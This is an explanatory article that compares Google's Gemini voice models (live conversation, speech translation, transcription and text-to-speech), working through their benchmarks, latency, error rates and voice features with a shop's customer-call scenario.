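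By Google's figures, Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% at high thinking, compared with 65.1% for 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. The gain is 14.5 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms, though McNeal's article calls it "about a 14% improvement". About one simulated call in five still fails, down from about one in three.

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about five points even if the second and third runs added no information. But the size of the gain depends on the version of the test. According to the Korean edition of its methodology, *음성 대 음성 벤치마킹 방법론*, Artificial Analysis replaced τ-Voice 1.0 with 2.0 in its overall index in December, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. Its main leaderboard table appears to show scores from version 1.0, since it gives Extended Thinking the same 68.6% that Wheatley reported in September.

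| Model | τ-Voice 1.0 | τ-Voice 2.0 | Task success with human callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 26.2% | about 23% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 37.7% | about 32% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | about 36% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 68.6% | 65.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 75.0% | 79.6% | 90.8% |

The approximate figures are calculated from Artificial Analysis's overall index, an average of four results including τ-Voice 2.0. The same calculation gives Google's 79.6% and 65.1% to within rounding, so the index appears to use the same scores.

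On the older version, 4 Live led Extended Thinking by only 6.4 points. It led plain 3.8 Live by more than 40 points on both versions, so businesses that used that cheaper September model for complicated requests have the most to gain from switching.

The results for 3.1 Flash Live also show how much harder a task becomes in conversation. At high thinking, it scored 90.8% on ComplexFuncBench Audio but only 37.7% on τ-Voice 1.0. The tasks and scoring differ, but ComplexFuncBench Audio also has a fixed context, while a τ-Voice caller responds to what the model says, so one misheard name can cause the rest of the call to go wrong.

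The last column comes from the Speech Agent Arena, in which people call two hidden models and complete the same task with each. Fifteen of its 35 scenarios involve tools, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering pizzas within a budget. To succeed, the model must make the correct final function call. Plain 3.8 Live had a higher success rate than either of the models that do more thinking, and more thinking did not help 3.1 Flash Live. For simple bookings, a shop may gain nothing from a higher thinking level.

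The result is the opposite on harder tasks. In τ-Banking, a model must search 698 documents for a fictional bank's policies before resolving a request. Extended Thinking scored 35.1% on this test in September, according to Wheatley, which corresponds to 34 of its 97 tasks.

A shop's own failure rate could differ from all of these figures. τ-Voice 2.0 uses two designed voices, while Artificial Analysis's version 1.0 included callers with strong Bengali, Sichuan and French accents, so the newer score is weaker evidence about such callers. Interruptions may affect Gemini more than accents do. When Ray and colleagues tested Google's 2.5 model on retail tasks, accents lowered its score from 45% to 44%, while interruptions, coughs and asides to other people lowered it to 33%.

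## How live speech translation works

Suppose the customer with the leaking kettle speaks only German and the shop assistant speaks only English. The call could be interpreted by Gemini's translation models, which work differently from the conversational models. Google's developer guide for the June model, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, compares a conversational model to an assistant and a translation model to an interpreter.

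The interpreter translates without waiting for pauses and doesn't answer anyone. It takes only sound as input and accepts no instructions, so the shop can't tell it to keep a product name in English or address customers with the formal "Sie" instead of "du". It also can't call functions, so it can't look up the order.

### Turn-by-turn and continuous translation

A turn-by-turn system waits for the speaker to finish before it translates. If the customer talks for 10 seconds and the system takes one more second to prepare the translation, the assistant hears the first translated word after 11 seconds. If the English takes as long to say as the German, the translation ends after 21 seconds.

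Older speech translators used a cascade of steps, transcribing speech, translating the text, and reading the translation aloud in a generic voice. According to Google's *How AI made Meet's language translation possible*, they often took 10 to 20 seconds, too long for a natural conversation.

A continuous system starts translating while the speaker is still talking and stays a few seconds behind. If it runs four seconds behind the customer, the same translation ends after about 14 seconds instead of 21.

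The older method still suits some conversations. "Where is the station?" takes two seconds to say, so waiting for the end adds little delay, and nobody has to listen to two voices at once. The system also has the whole sentence before it starts translating.

### When the verb comes last

The customer says, "Ich habe den kaputten Wasserkocher am Montag zurückgeschickt." In English this is "I sent the broken kettle back on Monday", but the German order is "I have the broken kettle on Monday sent back". The English verb comes straight after "I", but the customer says it last. Until then, the sentence could still end in "repariert" (repaired) or "weggeworfen" (thrown away).

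A continuous translator could guess "sent back", a likely phrase from someone phoning a shop about a broken kettle. If the guess is wrong, the shop assistant has already heard a false statement. Subtitles can change on screen, but a speech translator can only correct itself aloud.

It could also wait for the verb and fall behind, or rearrange the sentence, as human interpreters often do: "The broken kettle, on Monday I sent it back." Rearranging requires no guessing and lets the translation start after the fifth German word, but it sounds awkward.

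Researchers have turned the choice between guessing and waiting into explicit rules. In a simple one called wait-k, the translator listens to k words and then produces one word for each further word it hears. When it produces word t of the translation, it has heard

g(t) = k + t − 1

words of the original. "Sent" is the second English word and "zurückgeschickt" the eighth German one, so the translator needs k + 1 ≥ 8, or a k of at least 7. At 150 words a minute, seven words take 2.8 seconds. With a k of 3, it could start after 1.2 seconds, but it would have to choose the verb after hearing only "Ich habe den kaputten".

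A k of 7 would add unnecessary delay to sentences whose word order is the same in both languages. Adaptive systems avoid this by deciding at each step whether to keep listening or speak. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes the model as balancing the benefit of more context against the need to keep up, which suggests an adaptive method. The announcement doesn't explain how the model decides.

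### Gemini 3.5 Live Translate

The shop's software sends audio to the June model through the Live API in 100-millisecond pieces. The developer chooses the language to translate into, and the model detects the speaker's language. Google lists 76 languages, counting Chinese and Portuguese once each.

The earlier translator in Google Meet, Google's video-calling service, handled five languages and worked only to and from English. Google says the new model allows more than 2,000 language combinations in one meeting, which is consistent with the 2,415 pairs that 70 languages form (70 × 69 / 2).

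Language detection is less reliable with strong accents, rapid switches between languages, and similar languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. The developer guide says that these mistakes should affect only the transcript of the original speech and leave the translation accurate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) lists the same weakness but does not say that the translation stays accurate.

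Each session translates into one target language, so the shop would probably run two, one into English for the assistant and one into German for the customer. By default, the model produces no audio when the speech is already in the target language, so the English session is silent while the assistant talks. A developer can have the model repeat such speech instead, which would suit a listener who hears a mixed-language meeting only through the translator. Background noise can distort the repeated speech.

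Google designed the model for loud places, but warns in its cloud documentation that strong background chatter or people talking over each other can make the translation ambiguous. If the customer's partner joins in from across the kitchen, the model may not reliably separate their voices.

The model keeps the speaker's intonation, pace and pitch, so a listener can hear, for example, that a customer is annoyed. It has to express that mood within the rules of the new language rather than copy the pitch pattern of each sentence, because in languages such as Mandarin and Thai, pitch distinguishes one word from another.

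A translation spoken at the speaker's pace can also fall behind. If it takes 10% longer to say than the original, each minute of unbroken speech adds six seconds of delay. To avoid this, the model has to shorten the wording, catch up during pauses or talk faster than the speaker.

The model sometimes fails to imitate a speaker's voice. The voice may change after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. In a meeting, a listener could then attribute one person's remark to another. The developer guide adds that the model may give a speaker a voice of the wrong gender because of how the speech began. Google DeepMind's June model card also mentioned changes of gender, but the August version does not. The problem may have become rarer, though the card doesn't say so.

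### A faster start and a longer lag

Gemini 4 Live Translate starts speaking much sooner than the June model. However, its translation then runs further behind the speaker on average. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) gives these results from Google DeepMind's evaluation:

| Measure | 3.5 Live Translate | 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial wait | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
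| Average lag per word | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |
| Translation quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The initial wait, which fell by 43%, runs from the start of the original speech to the start of the translated speech. Time to first audio starts when the user stops talking, so the 1.83-second wait is not comparable with the 0.39 seconds for 4 Live. According to the June model card, Google measures the wait with voice activity detection, so an empty opener would count as the start of speech here too.

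To measure the lag, which rose by 20%, Google matches each word of the original with its counterpart in the translation. It then averages the time from the end of each original word to the start of the translated one. The lag doesn't grow by 4.81 seconds with every word.

Together, the two measures suggest that the new model starts translating sooner than the old one, but its lag then grows. If the first word takes 0.4 seconds to say and the first translated sound corresponds to it, that word lags by about 1.4 seconds with the new model and 2.8 seconds with the old one. For the average lag to be 4.81 seconds, many later words must lag far more than the first.

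Suppose the customer asks a question, its last word lags by the average amount, and the assistant answers as soon as that word arrives. Leaving out the word's duration, the customer hears the translated answer start after 4.81 + 1.83 = 6.64 seconds, sooner than the 7.20 seconds for the June model. But if the last word of the answer also lags by the average, the complete answer arrives later than with the June model, because the two lags add up to 9.62 seconds instead of 8.00.

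Someone following a talk may not notice an extra 0.8 seconds of delay. The delay matters more for directions given on the move, where the important word may come at the end of the sentence.

### English to Hindi

Google demonstrated the new model by translating a boat tour of Chicago from English into Hindi. It also reported better results for language pairs with very different word orders, including English and Hindi.

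In Hindi, the verb normally comes last. If an English-speaking guide says "The boat passes under the old bridge", the Hindi order is roughly "boat old bridge under passes". The translator receives the verb early but has to hold it back until it has translated the rest of the sentence.

At 150 words a minute, the guide finishes "passes" after 1.2 seconds and "bridge" after 2.8 seconds. A translator that kept the natural Hindi order would lag by at least 1.6 seconds on "passes", even if it needed no time to compute. The lag would be longer still because it would have to speak the words before the verb first.

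Better translation could therefore explain some of the increase in average lag. A model that follows English word order too closely may have a low lag but produce strange Hindi. But the new model may also speak more slowly or use longer wording. Separate lag and quality scores for each language pair would help show which explanation is right. If lag rose mainly in pairs with different word orders, such as English and Hindi, word order would be the likely cause.

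### What the accuracy test covers

The quality scores come from 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, an average of 125 per pair. The pairs include English to Hindi, English to Japanese and German to English.

Google scored the June model's translations with AutoMQM, in which a language model marks each error and rates how serious it is. AutoMQM automates a method used by human reviewers, who commonly deduct one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Translating "kettle" as "teapot" might be minor, while leaving out "not" would be major.

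Google's score runs from 0 to 1 and is more useful for comparing the two models on the same recordings than for counting errors. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 36% of the words were wrong. The increase of 0.10 is good evidence of improvement on this test, but the shop can't use it to work out how often a customer would be misunderstood.

The test also gives little evidence about most of the languages. The 76 listed for the June model make 5,700 possible translation directions (76 × 75), and Google tested 12 pairs. A good result from German to English is weak evidence about Kinyarwanda to Sinhala, because models usually have far less recorded speech and translated text to learn from in such languages. The automatic scorer may also be less reliable in them.

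The 12 pairs may have improved by very different amounts. The average gain would be the same if six improved by 0.20 and the other six did not improve at all.

Google ran the test through the Live API, so delays in the Translate app may differ depending on the user's phone, network and surroundings. The test also used short segments, which give little evidence of whether the delay or the voice gradually changes during an hour-long lecture.

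These are all Google's own measurements. When the June model came out, The AI Track's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Live Translate Across Translate, Meet, and AI Studio* reported that there were no independent results yet for delay, accuracy, accents or less widely supported languages. A business could run its own small test by having bilingual staff check recorded calls in its customers' languages, paying particular attention to numbers, dates and negatives.

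### Echo and the translated voice

Translation played through a loudspeaker can loop. If a phone on a table translates the customer's German into spoken English, its microphone may pick up the English. The session that translates into German then translates it back, as if the assistant had said it.

Headphones prevent most of this. A turn-by-turn system can also switch off its microphone while it plays the translation, but a continuous one can't, because it would miss what the speaker says in the meantime.

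Gemini 4 Live Translate has automatic echo reduction for speakers and wearable devices. Echo reduction software commonly estimates how its own output will sound at the microphone and subtracts that from the recording, leaving the person's voice. Google may use this method, or it may have trained the model to ignore its own speech. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live Translate* says the new model is better at ignoring its own echo, but gives no measurement.

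Google also says the new model produces a closer match to the speaker's voice. Researchers usually measure speaker similarity by having a neural network turn each recording into a vector that represents the voice. If a is the vector for the original and b the one for the translation, then

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A high score indicates that the two recordings sound like the same person. It doesn't show that the translation kept the customer's annoyance or stressed the right word.

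According to McNeal, Google claims the highest speaker similarity, the fastest start and consistent voice output "on the Pareto frontier of translation quality and latency". A model is on this frontier if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The claim seems to cover only models on the frontier, so a slower, less accurate translator could still imitate voices more closely.

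## How Gemini 3.5 Transcribe turns speech into text

If the shop wants written records of its calls to find out why customers return so many kettles, it could use Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026) announced this successor to Chirp 3. The model takes in audio and text but returns only text.

### Live and recorded audio

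Google offers one version for live audio and another for recordings. The live version works through the Live API and returns provisional text, then the final text of each passage. Speech Technology Magazine's *Google Releases Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* reports a delay of less than a second for this version. The recording version processes a complete file, so it can use the end of a sentence to interpret the beginning.

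Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists these differences:

| Feature | Live | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker labels | No | Up to eight speakers |
| Timestamps | For each utterance | For each word |
| Custom vocabulary | Up to 1,000 terms | Up to 1,000 terms |
| Longest audio on Google Cloud | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

The shop needs the recorded version to separate the customer's words from the assistant's. The model labels speakers `spk_1` and `spk_2` rather than by name, so the shop still has to work out who is who. Google's developer guide describes labels for three or more speakers as experimental, while Android Authority reported that they become experimental only at four. An ordinary call between two people is within both limits.

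Word timestamps let staff jump to the moment in the recording when a customer mentioned a leak, but Google warns that turning them on may make the transcript less accurate.

Through the Gemini API, the model accepts recordings of up to an hour, or up to 30 minutes with speaker labels or word timestamps. Google DeepMind gives the model's input limit as 96,000 tokens. At the Live API's rate of 25 tokens a second, that would hold 64 minutes of audio, close to the one-hour limit.

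### Languages

The model detects the language automatically and can follow a speaker who switches languages mid-sentence. If the shop knows its callers speak German and English, it can name both languages to improve accuracy.

Google advertises more than 85 languages, but its lists count regional varieties separately. Google Cloud's list has 86 entries, four of them for English, and covers 77 languages. Google marks only 30 entries, covering 24 languages, as "supported". The rest, including Czech, Thai, Hebrew and Egyptian Arabic, are "experimental".

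### Verbatim and smart transcripts

By default, the model writes down every word, including "um", repetitions and false starts. In smart mode, it removes these, adds formatting and applies spoken corrections, so the customer's "Thursday, um, no, Friday" becomes "Friday".

That makes a smart transcript worse as evidence. If the customer later complains that the parcel didn't come on Thursday, the verbatim version shows how the misunderstanding arose. Smart mode also doesn't work with speaker labels or word timestamps, so it suits dictated notes better than calls.

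Tidying speech can also change its meaning. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of Chinese meetings, with GPT-4o grading the transcripts from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored higher for fluency than TeleASR, a dedicated speech recogniser (4.54 against 4.07), but lower for fidelity to what the speakers meant (4.14 against 4.86). The study did not include 3.5 Transcribe, whose smart mode does a similar job.

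### How context can settle a doubtful word

A customer calls on a poor line and says, "There's no light when I plug it in. I think it's the lead." Here "lead" means the power cable, but it sounds much like "lid".

Many conventional recognisers match the sound to likely words, then use a small language model to check whether those words fit the few before them. This check doesn't help much to choose between "I think it's the lid" and "I think it's the lead", because both are normal English. A large language model that takes in audio can also use the previous sentence. If that sentence mentions a missing light, "lead" is more likely than "lid".

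Probability theory describes how the two kinds of evidence combine:

P(words | sound, context) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words | context)

The first factor on the right is how well the words match the sound, and the second is how likely they are in this conversation. Suppose the first factor is 0.6 for "lid" and 0.4 for "lead", while the second is 0.1 for "lid" and 0.9 for "lead" (invented figures). Multiplying the factors gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "lid" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "lead", so the probability of "lead" is 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%. A model like Gemini need not calculate the factors separately, but it has to take both into account.

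If the customer really did say "lid", the same context would lead the model to the wrong word.

Wang and colleagues measured both effects on Chinese sentences full of sound-alike words and names, using the character error rate, the share of characters a model gets wrong. Adding the earlier dialogue reduced the rate from 6.35% to 3.76% for one model, from 8.73% to 6.31% for another, and from 8.52% to 6.01% for the researchers' own model, UniGSR. But adding a profile of the speaker raised UniGSR's rate to 17.00%, apparently because the model relied more on the profile than on the sound.

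None of those three was a Gemini model, but there is broader evidence that language models help. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) found that the most accurate systems for English combined a speech encoder with a large language model.

The shop can give 3.5 Transcribe context through a custom vocabulary, such as a list of its product names and staff surnames. Google says lists of up to 100 terms usually work best, and advises against including everyday words. Google Cloud adds that the model follows the list more reliably when the developer also specifies the language.

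### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. Software compares the transcript with a reference, usually written or checked by a person, and counts the fewest changes that would make them match:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (added words), and N the number of words in the reference. If a transcript of 100 spoken words has three wrong words, one missing and one added, its error rate is (3 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 5%.

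The rate counts all errors equally, so writing "a kettle" for "the kettle" raises it as much as leaving out "not" or getting an order number wrong. It also doesn't account for who said each word, so a transcript with a perfect score could attribute the assistant's promise of a refund to the customer.

Testers usually remove differences in style before counting errors. Artificial Analysis' software ignores capitalization and filler words and treats "twenty five" and "25" as the same, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. Its results therefore don't show whether verbatim mode keeps every "um".

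### Accuracy and rival models

Google reports average word error rates for 3.5 Transcribe of 4.0% for live audio and 2.6% for recordings, figures that Fortin and Schaeff repeated in September. At 2.6%, a five-minute call of 750 words would contain about 20 errors.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* also gives 2.6% for recordings. Google could have taken its figure from the same test, so the match may not be independent confirmation. The test uses about eight hours of English. Half of the score comes from speech typical of calls to voice agents, a quarter from European Parliament speeches, and a quarter from company earnings calls.

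Twelve models on the leaderboard have lower error rates than Google's. The table shows some of them, along with OpenAI's model and two other Google models:

| Model | Developer | Word error rate | Speed (times real time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | 20 |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | 56 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | 342 |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.1% | 49 |
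| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.3% | 161 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | Google | 2.8% | 9 |
| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | 64 |
| Chirp 3 | Google | 4.3% | 31 |

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe makes about 40% fewer errors than Chirp 3 and is more than three times as fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, is almost as accurate as Gemini 3.5 Transcribe but takes 11 times as long.

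Google has lost ground to its rivals this year. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that in February, Gemini 3 Pro came second on an earlier version of the test with an error rate of 2.9%, although Google had not trained it specifically for transcription. The leader then had 2.3%, which would now rank ninth. The best model now makes about nine fewer errors per 1,000 words than 3.5 Transcribe. A shop might notice the difference in order numbers, but probably not in a summary of complaints.

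For live audio, the closest comparison is from June, before 3.5 Transcribe came out. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026), Cartesia's Ink-2 had the lowest error rate, 3.59%, and returned its final text 0.21 seconds after the end of speech. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime was second, at 3.64% and 0.14 seconds. Deepgram's Flux took 0.02 seconds but had an error rate of 7.36%. If Google's 4.0% error rate comes from the same test, its live model is slightly less accurate than the best two were in June.

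Error rates are much higher on other recordings. *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026), by the dictation app maker Superwhisper, reports an average of 8.2% over eight sets of recordings. The rate was 4.0% on a set of audiobook readings, 8.8% on earnings calls, 9.1% on spontaneous English and 10.7% on meetings. Artificial Analysis corrected the reference transcripts for its own earnings calls, which may explain part of the gap between its average and Superwhisper's. The shop's calls are closer to spontaneous speech than to audiobooks, so the shop should probably expect an error rate above Google's 2.6%.

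For other languages, Google DeepMind's *AI transcription* reports error rates of 5.50% for live audio and 5.04% for recordings on FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud in 102 languages. These averages cover only "a set of top languages and locales", so they are not very useful for judging accuracy in the experimental languages. Speech read aloud is also easier to transcribe than conversation.

### Text that nobody said

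A transcription model can produce fluent sentences that nobody said. The probability formula helps explain why. If the shop puts a caller on hold and the recording contains only music, no sentence matches the sound well. The second factor, how likely the words are in context, then determines the output, and the model may write "Thank you for your patience". An invented sentence like this is harder for staff to spot than a garbled word because it looks normal.

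Wang and colleagues tested seven systems on 520 clips of background noise, silence, music and speech too faint to understand, for which the correct output was no text. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote text for 56 of the clips (10.8%), averaging about 13 characters each time. The rates for the seven systems ranged from 5.4% to 16.0%. One system wrote text for only 6.9% of the clips but averaged 54 characters.

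Gemini 3.5 Transcribe was not among the seven, and there appears to be no published test of how often it invents text. Google DeepMind lists "hallucinations" as a possible limitation but gives no rate. The model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the result for 3.1 Pro is a reason for caution. However, tuning for transcription could have eased or worsened the problem.

The accuracy scores don't fill this gap. A silent recording has no words in its reference transcript, so N is zero and the word error rate is undefined. In recordings of speech, invented words count as insertions, but the total doesn't distinguish a made-up sentence from several small mistakes.

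The shop could use software to remove silence and hold music before transcription, but such filters can also remove real speech, such as a customer's "yes" to a refund. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a way to make Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, reject more clips that contain no speech. The original model almost never rejected real speech, but with the recommended version of the fix, it wrongly rejected 2.86% of clips from a set of clear readings.

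## How the text-to-speech models create and direct a voice

Suppose the shop learns from its transcripts that many customers don't know what to do with a leaking kettle, and decides to record a short guide for its website. Google's two text-to-speech models, which accept only text and return only audio, could read the guide aloud. They recite a script word for word, whereas Gemini 4 Live composes its own replies.

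### The two models

Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS for acting, complex dialogue, difficult pronunciations, regional dialects and long narration. Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS is the faster, cheaper model for large volumes of speech. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* suggests it for dubbing videos and making podcasts. Both models accept the same instructions, so the shop can draft its guide with one and switch to the other by changing a single setting.

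Flash TTS covers 130 languages and dialects. Flash-Lite lacks 29 of them, including some with many speakers, such as Thai, Swahili and Swedish. Google counts some languages twice because they have two scripts. Kashmiri, for example, has one entry for Arabic script and one for Devanagari.

### Choosing or describing a voice

The shop can start with 30 featured voices, each with a one-word description, such as "firm" for Kore, "upbeat" for Puck and "warm" for Sulafat. It can also choose from a library of more than 2,000 preset voices, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) and *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026). Google's own pages give figures ranging from "hundreds" to "thousands". Developers can filter the library by language, accent, pitch, perceived gender and intended use, so the shop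 could search for a low British voice suited to narration.

The library became available in the live models on 2 December, ten weeks after the text-to-speech launch, when Li and Crew announced Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate.

If no preset voice fits, the shop can describe the voice it wants, which is called voice design. A description might read "a woman in her fifties from Glasgow, with a low, slightly rough voice and an unhurried manner". Google returns a sample recording and an ID that the shop can use in later requests. A project can store up to 200 custom voices, and Google deletes any that go unused for a year.

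According to Google's product page, only Flash TTS offers voice design, but the developer guide lists it for both Flash TTS and Flash-Lite. One possible explanation is that Flash TTS creates the voice and Flash-Lite can then use it. Both models also offer voice replication, which copies a real person's voice with their consent.

In September, Google promised another option, remixing, which would create a new voice by modifying a preset one. It doesn't seem to be available yet. The developer guide doesn't list it among the four ways to get a voice and mentions it only in a footnote about storage, which says that using a custom voice as a base for remixing restarts the one-year limit. Google may therefore have built part of the feature already.

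### Stage directions

Google's previous text-to-speech model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, already let developers put short performance tags in a script (Meshram and Gubin, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, April 2026). Developers could also write longer directions into the text, but the model might read them aloud. The 3.8 models read everything in the script aloud except tags in angle brackets, which mark brief events such as a pause or a sigh. Directions for a whole turn go in a separate style field.

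The shop's guide might begin like this:

| Speaker | Style field | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | calm and friendly | `Is your kettle leaking? <short pause> Unplug it FIRST.` |
| Tom | worried, speaking rapidly | `<gasp> There's water all over the counter!` |
| Ana | calm and friendly | `Then dry the lead and find your order number. <short pause> It looks like this: B4150.` |

"Calm and friendly" should apply to Ana's whole turn, and the pause only to the moment after "leaking?". The capitals are a cue for the model to stress "FIRST". Tom's style field should make his line sound anxious and faster, and the gasp should come before the first word. In Ana's second turn, the pause gives listeners a moment before the order number.

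If Tom needs to calm down halfway through a line, the shop should split the line into two turns with different styles. The shop can also slow a passage with commas, dashes or an ellipsis. Google recommends tags only for sounds a person can make, so the shop would have to add the sound of a hissing kettle or a doorbell with other software.

Accent works differently from pace and emotion. In *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, Keverenge (2026) reported that the models can change dialect from one line to the next when directed. However, Google advises developers to set a permanent accent, or a speaker's age or gender, by choosing a regional voice or designing one, rather than by using the style field. For example, if Ana should always sound Scottish, the developer should specify that in the description of her voice.

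Google also recommends trying each script without style directions first, because most scripts don't need them. The models can infer much of the delivery from the words, and writing hesitations into the script, such as "oh, uh, yeah", can help more than a long description of the mood.

### Scenes with two speakers

The models can generate the exchange between Ana and Tom as one recording. Each turn has to name its speaker, and the shop assigns a voice to each name. The listener can also react while the other person talks. For this, the script puts the reaction between vertical bars:

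`Then dry the lead |right| and find your order number.`

Tom would say "right" during Ana's sentence. Longer overlaps, in which both people talk at once, work best with Flash TTS.

Google DeepMind recommends Flash TTS for both voice design and two-speaker dialogue, but developers can't combine the two in one request. A request can have at most two speakers, and in a two-speaker request both must use preset voices. If the shop designed Ana's voice itself, it would have to generate each turn separately and join the recordings, and it would lose the built-in overlaps unless it edited them in by hand.

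### Keeping the same voice for hours

Keverenge reported that the models can keep a voice consistent across hours of audio, which takes more than one request. A request can contain about 8,000 tokens of text, roughly 6,000 English words, or 40 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. The output limit of about 64,000 tokens would allow around 43 minutes if these models use 25 tokens for each second of sound, as the Live API does. A ten-hour audiobook would therefore need at least 15 requests, and the narrator would have to sound the same in all of them.

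The voice ID helps keep the voice consistent because it gives the model the same reference voice each time. According to Google, the most common cause of drift is a long description of the character carried over from older models. Even an instruction such as "do not switch speaker identity" makes drift worse, because the models rely first on the reference audio and extra text makes the output match it less closely. A publisher should design the narrator once, reuse the ID, and either leave the style field empty or repeat the same few words throughout.

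### The September benchmarks

Deutscher called the models "benchmark-topping" in his headline because of their results on tests by Hume AI, which develops and evaluates voice AI, and on Voice Arena, a ranking based on listeners' choices.

Hume is not a fully independent judge of Google's models. Alan Cowen, who co-wrote Google's September announcement, founded Hume before moving to Google. Deutscher also reported that Google evaluated the models using Hume's benchmark, so Google may have run the test itself.

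On Hume's overall quality index, which combines reliability and expressiveness, Flash TTS scored 0.920 and Flash-Lite 0.914. Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 came next with 0.840, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 0.783. The conversational version of ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 scored 0.769. Google DeepMind also published three narrower scores:

| Hume test | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Eleven v3 |
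|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like variation | 4.58 | 4.51 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| Two or more speakers | 4.14 | 4.10 | 3.60 | 3.85 |
| Following a single style tag | 4.34 | 4.32 | 4.31 | 3.89 |

The human-like variation score compares how much a voice changes between turns with how much a person's would. A low score means the voice changed too little or too much. Google improved more on this score than on the other two, but ElevenLabs still did best. The new models were hardly better than Gemini 3.1 at following one style tag, although Google presented finer control as a main reason to use them.

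Flash TTS also came first, narrowly, on Hume's test of voice design in English, with 71.4 to ElevenLabs' 70.8 and Inworld's 69.8. Its clearest advantage was in accents, where it scored 60.8 and ElevenLabs scored 45.4. It came last of the three on individual voice qualities, with 74.6 to ElevenLabs' 76.6. The shop therefore has a good reason to choose Google if it wants a Glasgow accent, but less reason if it mainly wants a rough or breathy voice.

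In Voice Arena, people compared voices without knowing which model had produced them. Google published results for seven languages:

| Language | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Best rival in Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1061 | 1087 | 1068 (Cartesia) |
| Japanese | 1232 | 1152 | 1048 (ElevenLabs) |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1104 | 1134 | 1080 (Cartesia) |
| Vietnamese | 1135 | 1156 | 1043 (ElevenLabs) |
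| Modern Standard Arabic | 1204 | 1181 | 1020 (ElevenLabs) |
| Hindi | 1106 | 1076 | 1104 (Cartesia) |
| Mexican Spanish | 1152 | 1146 | 1089 (Cartesia) |

A Google model led in every language, but the cheaper Flash-Lite beat Flash TTS in three of them, including English. Cartesia also beat Flash TTS in English and almost tied with it in Hindi.

Rankings like this commonly use Elo scores, which turn a difference of d points into an expected share of votes:

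P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If Voice Arena uses the standard scale, listeners would choose Flash TTS over ElevenLabs about 74% of the time in Japanese, but Flash-Lite over Cartesia only about 53% of the time in English.

### How the ranking has changed

Even before the September launch, Google was third on a separate ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. In early August, Speechify's Simba 3.2 led with 1,229 points, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus with 1,227 and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 1,212. At those scores, listeners would have chosen Simba over Gemini only about 52% of the time.

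Rivals released new models soon after Google did. On 28 September, five days after Google's launch, ElevenLabs replaced v3, the model Google had used in its comparison, with v4. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) reported in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* that v4 ranked first at Artificial Analysis and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests. Around the same time, 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS was first in Artificial Analysis' Controlled Voice Arena, with 1,177 points.

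Both claims could be true, because Artificial Analysis has two arenas. In its Provider Voice Arena, each model uses its own preset voices, so a company can gain votes by offering a pleasant voice. In the Controlled Voice Arena, all models copy the same recorded speakers, which makes it easier to compare the models themselves.

By late November, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus also led the Provider Voice Arena, with 1,349 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. The summary listed StepFun's StepAudio 3 TTS, Speechify's Simba 3.5 and the same Qwen model among the best for quality relative to price. Neither Gemini 3.8 model was on that list, and the summary did not give their ranks. "Benchmark-topping" fairly described the results on Google's chosen tests in September, but Google does not lead this ranking now.

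### What listeners' votes can't settle

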